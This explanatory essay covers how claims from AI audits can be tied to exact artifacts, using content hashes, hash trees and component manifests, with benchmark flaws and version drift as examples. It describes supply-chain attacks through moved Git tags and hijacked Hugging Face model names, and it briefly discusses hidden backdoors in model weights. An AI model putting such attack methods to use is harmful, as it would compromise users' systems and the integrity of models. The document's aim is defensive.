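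Anthropic has even changed its commitment on when to publish revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.1, it promised to publish a new version before any change took effect. Version 3.4 also allows it to publish on the day the change takes effect.

### Model specs

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. The company keeps the source text in a public repository, along with an archive of every released version since the second, dated February 12, 2025. According to OpenAI, the repository also has a sample of test prompts, each tagged with the part of the spec it tests.

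Some revisions could change whether a given answer complies with the spec. In September 2025 OpenAI placed its highest-ranking rules, now called "Root", above the instructions in system messages. The two previously had equal authority. If a system message contradicts a Root rule, the model should now follow the rule. The older ranking did not settle such conflicts. OpenAI revised the spec again in October and December.

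On August 18, 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should talk with teenagers and respond to false premises. It also removed guidance written for models that predate its reasoning models. Anyone who wants to judge those older models by that guidance now has to look in the archive.

The October 29 revision went further. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, such as honesty and faithfulness to human intent, changed some default behaviors and dropped most of its detailed advice on style. It explained the changes in a blog post, which it doesn't do for every update. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a tracking service's copy of OpenAI's notes, shows that the service first recorded the entry on this revision on November 6, although it recorded another OpenAI entry dated October 29 on that date. OpenAI may have added the entry a week late, or Releasebot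 may have missed it at first, so the entry's date doesn't prove that the public could read it that day.

The other entry announced that GPT-6 would give some ChatGPT users shorter and less flattering answers. OpenAI did not say in either entry that it had adjusted the model to fit the new spec.

The archive records versions of the text but not which models were trained or tested on them. Suppose OpenAI releases a model in September 2026. Its employees might have trained it on the December 2025 text, tested it against the August text, and already been using a draft of the October one. This would be consistent with the archive. Readers would need OpenAI to state which version it used to train each model and which it used to test it.

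Without that information, a model's score for following the spec is hard to interpret. A model can score higher because it behaves better or because the new text asks for something it already did. For example, part of the improvement that OpenAI reported in February 2025 may have come from changes to the policies.

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, before using it to train any model, according to the magazine THE Journal. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Testing a current Microsoft model against the draft can show how closely the two happen to match, but not whether training on the code works. The same test could show that in 2027 if Microsoft identifies the version it used.

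### Test suites

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. The model gets a description of a fault and the program's code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes or failed on some operating systems. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The new name made it clear that scores on the two sets were not comparable.

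The new set had faults too. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of its tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent), according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, so a working fix could fail for using another name. If the other 418 tasks are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

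An invented model shows how much a correction could matter. It passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones.

| Change | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 of 500 | 80.0% |
| The owner removes the 82 faulty tasks | 369 of 418 | 88.3% |
| The owner corrects the tests, and 40 rejected fixes now pass | 440 of 500 | 88.0% |
| The owner makes lenient tests stricter, and 20 incomplete fixes now fail | 380 of 500 | 76.0% |
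| The tester allows several attempts per task, and the model solves 25 more | 425 of 500 | 85.0% |

The model is the same in every row, and in the first four it gives exactly the same answers. If the owner kept the name "SWE-bench Verified" throughout, readers could mistake any of these differences for a change in the model's ability. A useful label would identify the task set, the scoring code and the number of attempts.

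A score can also lose its meaning when nobody has edited the suite. SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, whose code many AI developers use to train models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later release of the software.

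OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro as well and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

The audit's automated review identified 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers identified 249. Removing them would leave 531 or 482 tasks, so two people could each publish a score on a "cleaned" SWE-bench Pro but have used different sets of tasks. Some corrections would lower scores, because some tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes and would need stricter ones. The best model's score of 80.3 percent means it passed about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the automated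 review called broken.

Settings can change under the same name as well. ChatGPT users could choose how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on an answer, with options including "Extended". On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two other options and accidentally reduced it for Extended too. It restored the old level on February 4 and explained the mistake in its release notes. Scores from the same test suite run on Extended in early January and again later that month would not have been comparable, even though the model and setting names were unchanged.

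## Identifying a file by a hash of its contents

Labels such as "SWE-bench Verified" and "Extended" can mislead because they don't depend on the tasks or settings they stand for. A cryptographic hash function computes a label, called a digest, from a file's contents. The function is a published procedure that turns a file of any length into a short digest, and it gives the same digest for the same file on every computer. It uses no secret key, so a document's author and its critics can each compute the digest.

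CS 161's *Cryptographic Hashes*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, Berkeley, describes how Alice and Bob can check whether their one-gigabyte documents are identical. Each computes a digest, and they compare the digests. They have to exchange the digests over a channel they trust. If a website posts a file and its digest side by side, an intruder can replace both. The auditor's report from March would be a better place for the digest of Policy 3, because the developer doesn't control the report.

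SHA-256 is one of the most widely used hash functions. It adds padding to the file, including a record of the file's length, and cuts the result into blocks of 512 bits. It mixes the blocks, one after another, into a 256-bit value that starts the same for every file. Each block takes 64 steps of additions, rotations and other simple operations. The final 256 bits are the digest, which people usually write as 64 characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and letters a to f.

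The first two digests below come from Live Verify's *What a one-way hash is*. The other two come from *Examples of hashing* on BabyPips, a website that teaches currency trading.

| Input | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
| The King James Bible, as a plain text file | 2623a56935731e3628e86114f5e776a14b6f61225c5c29791f31e40ff6e6774e |
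| BabyPips.com is cool as ice. | a58e12fac905b8f84ea2f64f888191a4b66a67cc45f8e7b7b0f94c37a134cb57 |
| BabyPips.com is cool as lice. | b8784eaeb1fc50719b2041fb1aee30ff91516529ccb65b4b446cc4d5f6b4eb95 |

A five-letter word and the whole Bible have digests of the same length. The last two sentences differ by one word, but their digests match in only 3 of 64 positions, and two random digests would match in four on average. If a developer changed "must" to "may" in a safety policy, the digest would change in the same way. Readers could tell from the digests that the text had changed, but not where or by how much.

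### Three kinds of attack

There are far more possible files than digests, so some files must share one. A good hash function makes such files too hard to find. In NIST's *Hash Functions*, the US standards agency defines three properties:

- Preimage resistance: given only a digest, nobody can feasibly find a file that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest.
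- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest.

Suppose an honest institute publishes the digest of Suite 2. An intruder who wants to substitute an easier set of questions has to find one with the same digest, which is called a second preimage. A dishonest developer writing Policy 3 has more freedom. Before publishing anything, the developer can look for a strict policy and a lenient one with the same digest, then show the auditor the strict one and produce the lenient one later. Both would match the digest in the auditor's report. The hash function therefore needs to be collision resistant when others don't trust the file's author.

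Matching a given SHA-256 digest by trial and error takes about 2^256 attempts, but finding a collision, meaning any two files with the same digest, takes only about 2^128. Among *N* files there are about *N*²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so a match becomes likely once *N* is around 2^128. That is still about 340 billion billion billion billion files. For very long files, an attacker can find a second preimage in somewhat fewer than 2^256 steps. By NIST's formula, a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 2^222 steps, which is far out of reach.

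Preimage resistance matters when someone publishes a digest and keeps the content private, but it gives little protection if the content is easy to guess. In 2026 the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a digest of the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper, so that he could later prove he had known it. According to a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), Michael DeBono used AI models to guess plausible titles until the digest of one matched. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a secret random value to the title before hashing it.

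### When a hash function weakens

SHA-1, an older function with 160-bit digests, shows how a hash function can fail. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, announced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. Finding them took about 2^63 computations, which used 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-processor time (Google, 2017). Trial and error would have taken about 2^80 computations, roughly 130,000 times as many. Signing software usually signs a file's digest, so a signature on one of the two files is also valid for the other (*CWI, Google announce first collision for Industry Security Standard SHA-1*, 2017).

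People who followed official advice had years to prepare. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

SHA-256 is much more secure. Wain (2026), in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, found preimages for versions that run only 19 or 20 of the 64 steps. The 20-step attack takes about 191 hours on one ten-core Apple processor. The theoretical attack that reaches the most steps, 47, would need about 2^255.6 evaluations, only slightly fewer than guessing.

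AI has begun to speed up this research. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to attack simplified versions of Keccak, the function behind the newer SHA-3 standard. The agents found a collision in a six-round version with 160-bit digests, solving a public challenge that had been open for fifteen years. Running the language models for this and twelve other results cost less than $1,000. SHA-3 uses 24 rounds and longer digests, so the collision doesn't carry over to it.

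Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Anthropic's more widely reported results of November 30 concern structured lattices. Some newer encryption and signature standards depend on these mathematical objects, but SHA-256 does not. In July, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) argued in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that language models would not break the branch of cryptography that includes hash functions. He may be right, but AI has improved quickly since July, and preparing for a weaker SHA-256 takes little work.

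Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, recommends designing systems so that people can switch algorithms without rebuilding everything. Ben-Sasson has an interest in the subject as the head of a company that works on hash-based cryptography. The advice also applies to hash functions. A reference should name its function, as in "sha256:77e2…", so that later readers know how to check it. An author can also publish a SHA3-256 digest beside the SHA-256 one. To cheat, someone would then need two different files that match each other under both functions.

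If researchers find weaknesses in SHA-256, whoever keeps the archived files should compute new digests with a stronger function and publish them next to the old ones. They should do this before anyone can produce collisions, because otherwise a dishonest author could choose which of two colliding files to carry over. Old digests can remain useful even after collisions become possible. If someone can show that a SHA-1 digest dates from 2000, the author could hardly have prepared a collision, and anyone who wanted to swap the file today would need a second preimage. A SHA-1 digest first published in 2026 deserves less trust, because its author could have prepared a collision.

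### One digest for four files

The auditor's claim in March depended on four artifacts, which a hash tree can cover with one digest. In the calculation below, H is SHA-256 and a comma means one item follows another in the input.

```
a    = H(0, weights of Assistant 4)
b    = H(0, Prompt 7)
c    = H(0, Suite 2)
d    = H(0, Policy 3)

e    = H(1, a, b)
f    = H(1, c, d)

root = H(1, e, f)
```

The markers 0 and 1 distinguish files from pairs of digests. Without them, someone could join the digests *a* and *b* and pass off the result as a file in the set.

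Suppose the auditor prints only the root in the report. A regulator later asks the developer for Policy 3 and wants to know whether it is the text from March. The developer sends the policy together with *c* and *e*, the sibling digests along the path to the root. The regulator then does three calculations:

1. Hash the policy to get *d*.
2. Hash *c* and *d* together to get *f*.
3. Hash *e* and *f* together, and compare the result with the root in the report.

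If the developer has changed a word of the policy, the regulator gets a different *d*, and therefore a different *f* and a different root. The developer could send a false *c* or *e* to try to get the original root, but finding one that works would mean finding a collision in SHA-256. A successful check proves that this policy was one of the files used to compute the root, but not that the developer followed it. The regulator can do the check without seeing the weights, the prompt or the test questions.

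The proof stays short for large collections because doubling the number of files adds only one sibling digest. A proof for one file in a million needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes structures of this kind for training data. A developer could publish a root for a dataset and later prove that an item was or wasn't in it. If the developer sorts the entries before building the tree, they can prove that an item was absent by showing the two neighboring entries it would have fallen between.

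### Two cases in which people trusted a name

Content addressing means referring to an artifact by its digest, a hash of its contents, so the reference changes when the content does. Two incidents in 2025 show what can happen when software doesn't pin a digest.

The first involved GitHub Actions, which are scripts that software projects run automatically, for example when a programmer proposes a change. One of them, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a change affects. Most projects referred to it by a version tag such as v35. A commit is a recorded state of a project, and its ID is based on its contents. On March 14 and 15, 2025, an attacker moved the tags from v1 through v45.0.7 to one malicious commit, whose ID begins with 0e58ed8, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*.

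The malicious code searched the memory of the machine running it for passwords and access keys and printed them in the project's log, which anyone could read if the project was public. More than 23,000 projects were exposed, according to a copy of GitHub's advisory at Ecosyste.ms. TAG Security's *tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromise* attributes the spread to users' reliance on tags that the attacker could move. A project that had already pinned a safe commit would have kept running the safe code even after the attacker moved the tags.

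The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) that the attack might have begun with another compromised action, reviewdog/action-setup. Pinning one action doesn't pin the other actions it calls by tag, so developers have to check those too. CISA told users to update the reviewdog action to "3f401fe", the first seven characters of a commit ID. Seven characters allow only about 268 million combinations, and an ordinary computer can quickly produce another commit that begins with the same seven, so a pin needs the full ID.

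The other case involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. Programs usually request a model by its author and model name, so a stranger who took over "DentalAI", their invented example account, could upload a harmful model under the original's name.

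If the owner deletes the account, users might notice because requests for the model fail until someone registers the account's name again. They have less warning if the owner first transfers the model to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and they keep working. If the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model without any interruption.

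Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI, which lets customers run models from Hugging Face. They found models that Google still listed as verified although the authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model with hidden code that gave them remote control of the machine running it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to a container with limited permissions. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. After they told Google in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and stopped customers from deploying them.

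Hugging Face's rules let strangers take over the names without stealing a password. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* repeats the experts' advice to pin models to specific commits and keep copies in a trusted place. A program with a pinned commit would have failed to find it in the stranger's repository, which is inconvenient but safe.

Git, container software and Hugging Face all offer both kinds of reference:

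| System | Name that can lead to new content | Reference computed from content | What that reference covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | Tag, such as v35 | Commit ID | The project's files, the author's message and date, and the ID of the previous commit |
| Containers | Tag, such as alpine:3.21 | Image digest | A list of the image's parts and settings, each with its own digest |
| Hugging Face | Author and model name | Commit ID | The model's files at one point in their history |

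Each Git commit ID depends on the one before it, so nobody can rewrite a project's past without changing all the later IDs. A container digest can identify a list of images, one for each type of processor, so two computers that pin the same digest may run different files.

Most Git projects still compute their commit IDs with SHA-1, although Git now checks for signs of the known collision attack. SHA-1's weakness to collisions matters less when the author is honest, because an intruder would need a second preimage, which is different content with the same hash as the original. Someone who distrusts the author should also record a SHA-256 digest of the files.

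### The cost of pinning

A project that pinned a safe version of changed-files in February 2025 avoided the attack in March but also stopped receiving fixes, the tradeoff that Docker warns about. Projects usually handle this by reviewing each update to the pin, but someone has to actually check the change before it is merged. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, the tj-actions attacker made the malicious commit look like the work of Renovate, a program that proposes such updates. The attacker added the commit to a genuine Renovate proposal, and the project's settings merged it automatically.

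Waiting before installing an update also helps. StepSecurity, a security company, detected the attack on March 14, so a project that always waited a week would probably have heard about it in time. But waiting a week to install an urgent security fix gives attackers a week to exploit the flaw. Projects can reasonably have a faster procedure for security fixes, as long as somebody still reviews them.

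Customers who use a model on the provider's servers can't pin it this way at all, because they have no weights to hash.

### When the digest changes and the document does not

A digest depends on every byte, including bytes that no reader cares about. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, recorded these digests for OpenAI's page about its Frontier Governance Framework:

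```
September 2, 2026
77e2facc18582689bc7ed3324279ae361c9e95fa3b5e6d88e1bdc9bcc79be11b

September 4, 2026
5cf8880cb2a1a5d3b50ceda39753b694fdfea6c9913a89bf30a6923d34345123
```

OpenAI had not changed the substance of the framework. It had published a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and a link to it appeared in the "Keep reading" list at the bottom of the page. An older article about data retention dropped off the list. The recorded text also gained the word "Loading…" and lost a message about video playback.

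ConductAtlas correctly rated the change as minor but wrongly reported in its summary that OpenAI had removed a link to an article about an incident at Hugging Face. Its own side-by-side comparison shows the link in both versions. Someone who receives an alert like this has to look at the two texts to check it, which is possible only if the archive kept them.

The page's digest could also stay the same when the framework changes. The page only links to the framework, which is a separate document, so OpenAI could replace it without changing the page's text. Anyone who wants to track the framework should hash the framework file itself, exactly as OpenAI supplies it, and keep a copy.

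Some policies exist only as web pages, with menus and links around the text. An archive can then use a canonical form, an agreed way of writing a document as bytes. It might keep the title, main text and footnotes, remove the menus and related links, and use one standard character encoding and one style of line ending. Live Verify illustrates why such rules are useful with the King James Bible. Two copies from different sources will almost certainly have different digests because of details such as line endings, fonts and hidden metadata. The archive has to publish its rules with the digest because other people can't reproduce the digest without them.

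A canonical form can also hide a change that matters. If an archive's rules removed footnotes, Anthropic could have added or deleted the footnote about lowering safeguards in its old scaling policy without changing the digest. A rule that ignored punctuation would treat limits of 1.5 percent and 15 percent as the same text. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line can determine whether an instruction runs, so a rule that removed them could give two different scoring programs the same digest. A dishonest author who knows what the rules leave out can make changes there.

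Hashing the exact bytes is safer for weights, prompts and evaluation code. Even an extra blank line in a system prompt reaches the model and can affect its answer. For policies, an archive can publish one digest of the original file and another of its canonical form. If only the original's digest changes, the difference is probably cosmetic, and a person can check by comparing the stored copies.

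### Identity and trustworthiness

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), argues that recording facts about AI models on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, doesn't make the models trustworthy. A developer can record false information about training data. Even accurate information about the data doesn't settle how a model will behave, because the training method matters too. Outsiders usually can't check the weights by repeating the training, since it involves random variation. Even with the weights, they have no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. The survey concludes that a hash of the weights provides even less assurance than such a record, because knowing which model is in use doesn't show that it can be trusted.

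Contrary to some common claims, publishing a dangerous model's digest does not make the model less dangerous. A matching digest on a downloaded file also does not show that the file is safe to run.

But people need to confirm which model they have before they can use any other evidence about it. If an auditor tests a weights file and prints its digest in the report, a hospital can check that it has downloaded the same file. It then has whatever assurance the audit provides. Allen and colleagues accept this use and suggest that organizations publish hashes of open-weight models so that users can confirm they have an authentic, unmodified copy.

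Digests also help people identify harmful files and code. If researchers find a backdoor in a model and publish the digest of its weights, anyone with a copy can check whether it is the same file, even if someone has renamed it. After the tj-actions attack, projects could not tell from the version tag v35 whether they had run the malicious code, because the tag pointed to different code on March 13 and March 14. CISA told projects to look for workflows that had run the malicious commit, whose ID, beginning 0e58ed8, referred to the same code on both days.

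## Deciding which components a claim must cover

A digest can show that a file is the one the auditor tested, but someone must first choose which files to hash. Suppose the auditor's March report included digests for the model, the prompt, the test suite and the policy, and the developer then replaced the request filter without changing those four files. In June every digest would still match, even if the service refused far fewer than 97 percent of the requests.

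The argument for a longer list has four steps:

1. The claim is about behavior, namely how often the service refuses dangerous requests.
2. That behavior depends on several components, and the weights are only one of them.
3. A change to an unlisted component can therefore make the evidence obsolete while every listed digest still matches.
4. So the auditor should list every component that can affect the tested property. Such a list, with a digest for each artifact, is a manifest.

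*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the second step. Six current models answered questions about the US midterm elections using the same saved search results each time. Only a short note about the user in the model's memory varied. When the note named a publisher the user liked, that publisher appeared among the first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. When the note said the user distrusted the mainstream media, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation in 54 percent of its answers, up from 24 percent. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article. A note about a houseplant made no detectable difference.

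The fourth step is harder to defend, because nobody knows in advance everything that can affect a refusal. The components a claim must cover also depend on the property being claimed. A claim about the bare model's skill at mathematics can leave out a filter for weapons requests, but a claim about the service's refusals can't. When it is unclear whether a component matters, it is safer to list it. Listing one that doesn't matter may cause a false alarm, which someone can investigate, but if the auditor omits one that does, a change to it will raise no alarm.

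### From the weights to the answer

Weights need other software to produce an answer. A tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens, and inference code calculates a probability for each possible next token. Sampling settings determine how the program chooses the next token from these probabilities. Under some settings, it always takes the most probable one. Other settings make it choose partly at random, so a dangerous request may get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

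Number precision matters because many hosts round the weights or the calculations to save memory and time. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 commercial services that ran the same open model. Accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition ranged from 41.5 to 51.0 percent, a difference of only about three of the competition's 30 questions. But the six services with lower precision also did worse on a set of 500 problems, by 5.5 points on average, which is harder to attribute to chance.

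Results can vary even when the weights and their precision stay the same. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests a computer handles together). Although the program always chose the most probable token, one model's accuracy on a 30-question test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

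The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can decide a near tie between two words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 percent to 46.64, and the two answers differed from that word on. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

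The model also responds to the text it receives, which includes the rendered prompt, tool descriptions, documents from a search and memories about the user. The operator may not have written all of it. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer even with a custom system prompt, so OpenAI was evidently adding the date itself.

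In February 2026 a developer described how this interfered with a test, in a forum thread called *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The model had to read search results from a particular day and choose the next suitable date for an appointment, so it had to treat that day as the current date. The developer told four models to act as if it were February 6. Two Gemini models and gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 did so, but gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 gave the date as February 12 and explained that a system message containing that date took priority.

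The developer could have hashed the test's own prompt and found the same digest every day, even though the text the model received changed with the date. The developer asked OpenAI for a way to remove or override the date. People who run a downloaded model can change the date themselves. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, kept the date constant in a Llama model's template so that test runs would be comparable.

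Other programs affect which requests reach the model and which answers reach the user. Safety classifiers block some requests and answers, and a router may send different requests to different models. A provider can also intervene in only some requests, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, so a manifest needs to include both the intervention and the rule that triggers it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, reports that the site's team can't verify whether a proprietary model's answer also involved routing, extra processing or tools.

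A claim must also cover the scoring code. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting a final answer from a model's text. Measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent, although the model's output was the same.

### A manifest for Assistant 4

The auditor's manifest might look like this, with the digests shortened to fit the page:

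```
CLAIM                refused 388 of 400 requests, March 10

MODEL
weights              sha256:41d09c...
tokenizer            sha256:9be27a...
number precision     16-bit
inference code       sha256:c3380f...
hardware             8 processors, batches of 16
sampling             always the most probable token

TEXT THE MODEL RECEIVED
Prompt 7 template    sha256:07fa61...
rendered prompts     sha256:e5127b...  (all 400, in one file)
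tool descriptions    sha256:58c4d3...
search results       sha256:b2906e...  (saved during the test)
memory               switched off

AROUND THE MODEL
request filter       sha256:6ad1f8...
router               none, according to the developer
other interventions  none, according to the developer

TEST
Suite 2 requests     sha256:d7730b...
scoring code         sha256:1f4ec9...
Policy 3             sha256:a09d52...
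```

The two entries that read "none" depend on the developer's word, because a digest can identify a listed component but can't show that the list is complete. An auditor who reached the model only through an API would also have to rely on the developer for most of the other entries. For the weights, that auditor could record the model name in each request and the name the provider returned, as Hagar did.

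Software companies use similar lists, called software bills of materials, to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects their products. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on the minimum contents of an AI version. These contents include digests of models and datasets, but whoever fills in the list may enter "unknown" for a model file they can't access. Input and output filters appear only as examples of security controls to describe, and the system prompt has no entry. A developer could follow the guidance completely and then replace a filter without changing any digest in the document.

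Some researchers have proposed more detailed lists of components. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes digests of the system prompt and the initial memory, and a certificate from the provider when the weights are secret. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds batch size, precision and processor type.

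Developers often publish too little to fill in even a basic list of a model's components. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every document had the required entries, such as a serial number, but only 39 percent named a dataset and only 211 had a meaningful description of the model. The tool could use only what developers had published, so their internal records may be more complete.

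A company also needs a rule for missing entries. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose an automatic check that quarantines a model when the evidence about it is insufficient. They haven't yet tested the design, but with it a company would treat an "unknown" entry as a reason to stop and investigate.

### Hard cases

Suppose a phone maker compresses Assistant 4 by rounding each weight to one of sixteen values. The copy has a new digest, so the audit doesn't cover it. This strictness is justified because compression can make a model less safe without making its text worse. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

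Compression can also make a model more cautious. Kaya found that one compressed model complied with harmful requests more often than the original in one test, and that another complied less often in a different test. Milder, 8-bit compression changed the verdict on 3 to 10 percent of individual requests but had no significant effect on the overall rate. Both researchers studied models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may be less affected, but the phone maker would still have to test its own copy.

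Reordered weights raise the opposite problem. Engineers can rearrange the units inside a neural network layer, along with all their connections, and this changes the file's digest. In exact arithmetic, the network still computes the same function, just as 2*a* + 3*b* equals 3*b* + 2*a*. On a real computer, the new order can change the rounding, so a few answers may differ, as they do when the hardware changes. If the developer publishes the rearrangement, anyone who has the audited file can apply it and check that the result has the new digest. People without the file have to trust someone who has done this, or ask for a new test.

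Other components need to change too often to be fixed. A developer may update the request filter every day to block new attacks, and freezing it to keep an audit valid would make users less safe. The auditor can instead specify a check that each new filter must pass, such as blocking at least 98 percent of a fixed set of harmful requests.

A developer can't freeze live search results, because the web changes and is outside its control. Hagar gave the models a substitute search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. This makes a test repeatable, but the result applies only to the model using those articles. To learn about the live service, the auditor also has to run tests with live searches and save what the searches return.

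A prompt that differs for each user has no single digest. The auditor can instead hash the template and list each variable's possible values. If a variable holds one of four countries, the auditor can test all four, but if it can hold any text, as a variable in Grok's published templates could, the auditor can test only a sample. The developer can also record a digest of every rendered prompt, so that an investigator can later check whether a stored copy matches the text the model received for a particular user.

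### When every claim lapses at once

These cases suggest an objection to tying commitments to fixed content. If the date in the prompt changes at midnight and the filter changes every morning, a strict manifest stops matching the running service within a day, and nobody can apply the March result to it. Worse, readers who see a mismatch every day will learn to ignore mismatches, including important ones. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for AI bills of materials, addresses the similar problem of keeping records current for AI systems that change continuously, without regenerating the records often.

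The auditor can avoid this by dividing the components into three classes.

| Class | Components of Assistant 4 | What the result covers | What the class gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Weights, tokenizer, precision, inference code, prompt template | This content only | Flexibility: a harmless change or an urgent fix also ends the claim |
| Allowed to vary within stated limits | Request filter, hardware, batch size | Any version that passes the stated check | Certainty: a version can pass and still fail on requests outside the check |
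| Declared as variable | Date, live search results, user memories | The values the auditor tried | Assurance about every value that nobody tried |

A limit must be stated as a number, and the test must be large enough to support it. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Equal scores are weak evidence of equivalence, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. In 128 of 145 comparisons where the two versions had identical accuracy, they got different questions right.

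Singh's method gives the number of questions needed to compare two versions on the same test:

*n* = 6.18 × *d* / *m*²

Here *d* is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and *m* is the permitted difference in overall score. With *n* questions, two equally good versions have about a 60 percent chance of passing at the usual 5 percent error rate. Singh gives the chance as 80 percent, but that requires a factor of 8.56 instead of 6.18, because the test has to rule out both a rise and a fall larger than *m*. For example, the auditor may want to show that a new filter changes the refusal rate by no more than two points, when the old and new filters lead to different outcomes on 4 percent of requests. A 60 percent chance of passing takes 6.18 × 0.04 / 0.02², or about 620 requests, and an 80 percent chance takes about 860. Suite 2 has only 400, so the auditor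 would need more requests or a wider margin.

Components declared variable still need records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate months later, the bank must know which model, prompt template and settings were active at the time and which customers had access to the feature.

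The manifest should also state what triggers a retest:

- The digest of an exact component changes.
- A new version of a component with limits fails its check. The developer should compare each version with the one from March, because thirty daily updates can each pass a comparison with the day before and still add up to a large change.
- The service gains a component that the manifest lacks, such as a new tool.
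- A variable moves outside the range the auditor sampled, for example when the service opens in a new country.
- Six months pass without a test.

Software can check for some of these triggers by comparing manifests. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) planted 33 changes in the records of 13 open-source agents, including new tools and disabled logging. Their program correctly identified the type of every change. But they edited the records rather than the agents, so the experiment doesn't show that the program would catch a change that a developer never recorded.

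The auditor should assign each component to a class before the test and publish the classes with the result. A developer has an incentive to classify as many components as possible as variable, because changing a variable component rarely ends a claim. If Assistant 4's weights were classified as variable, the developer could replace the whole model and keep citing the 97 percent. Laws that require a new assessment when a system is "substantially modified" call for a similar judgment about which changes matter.

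## Fixing a document that cannot be published

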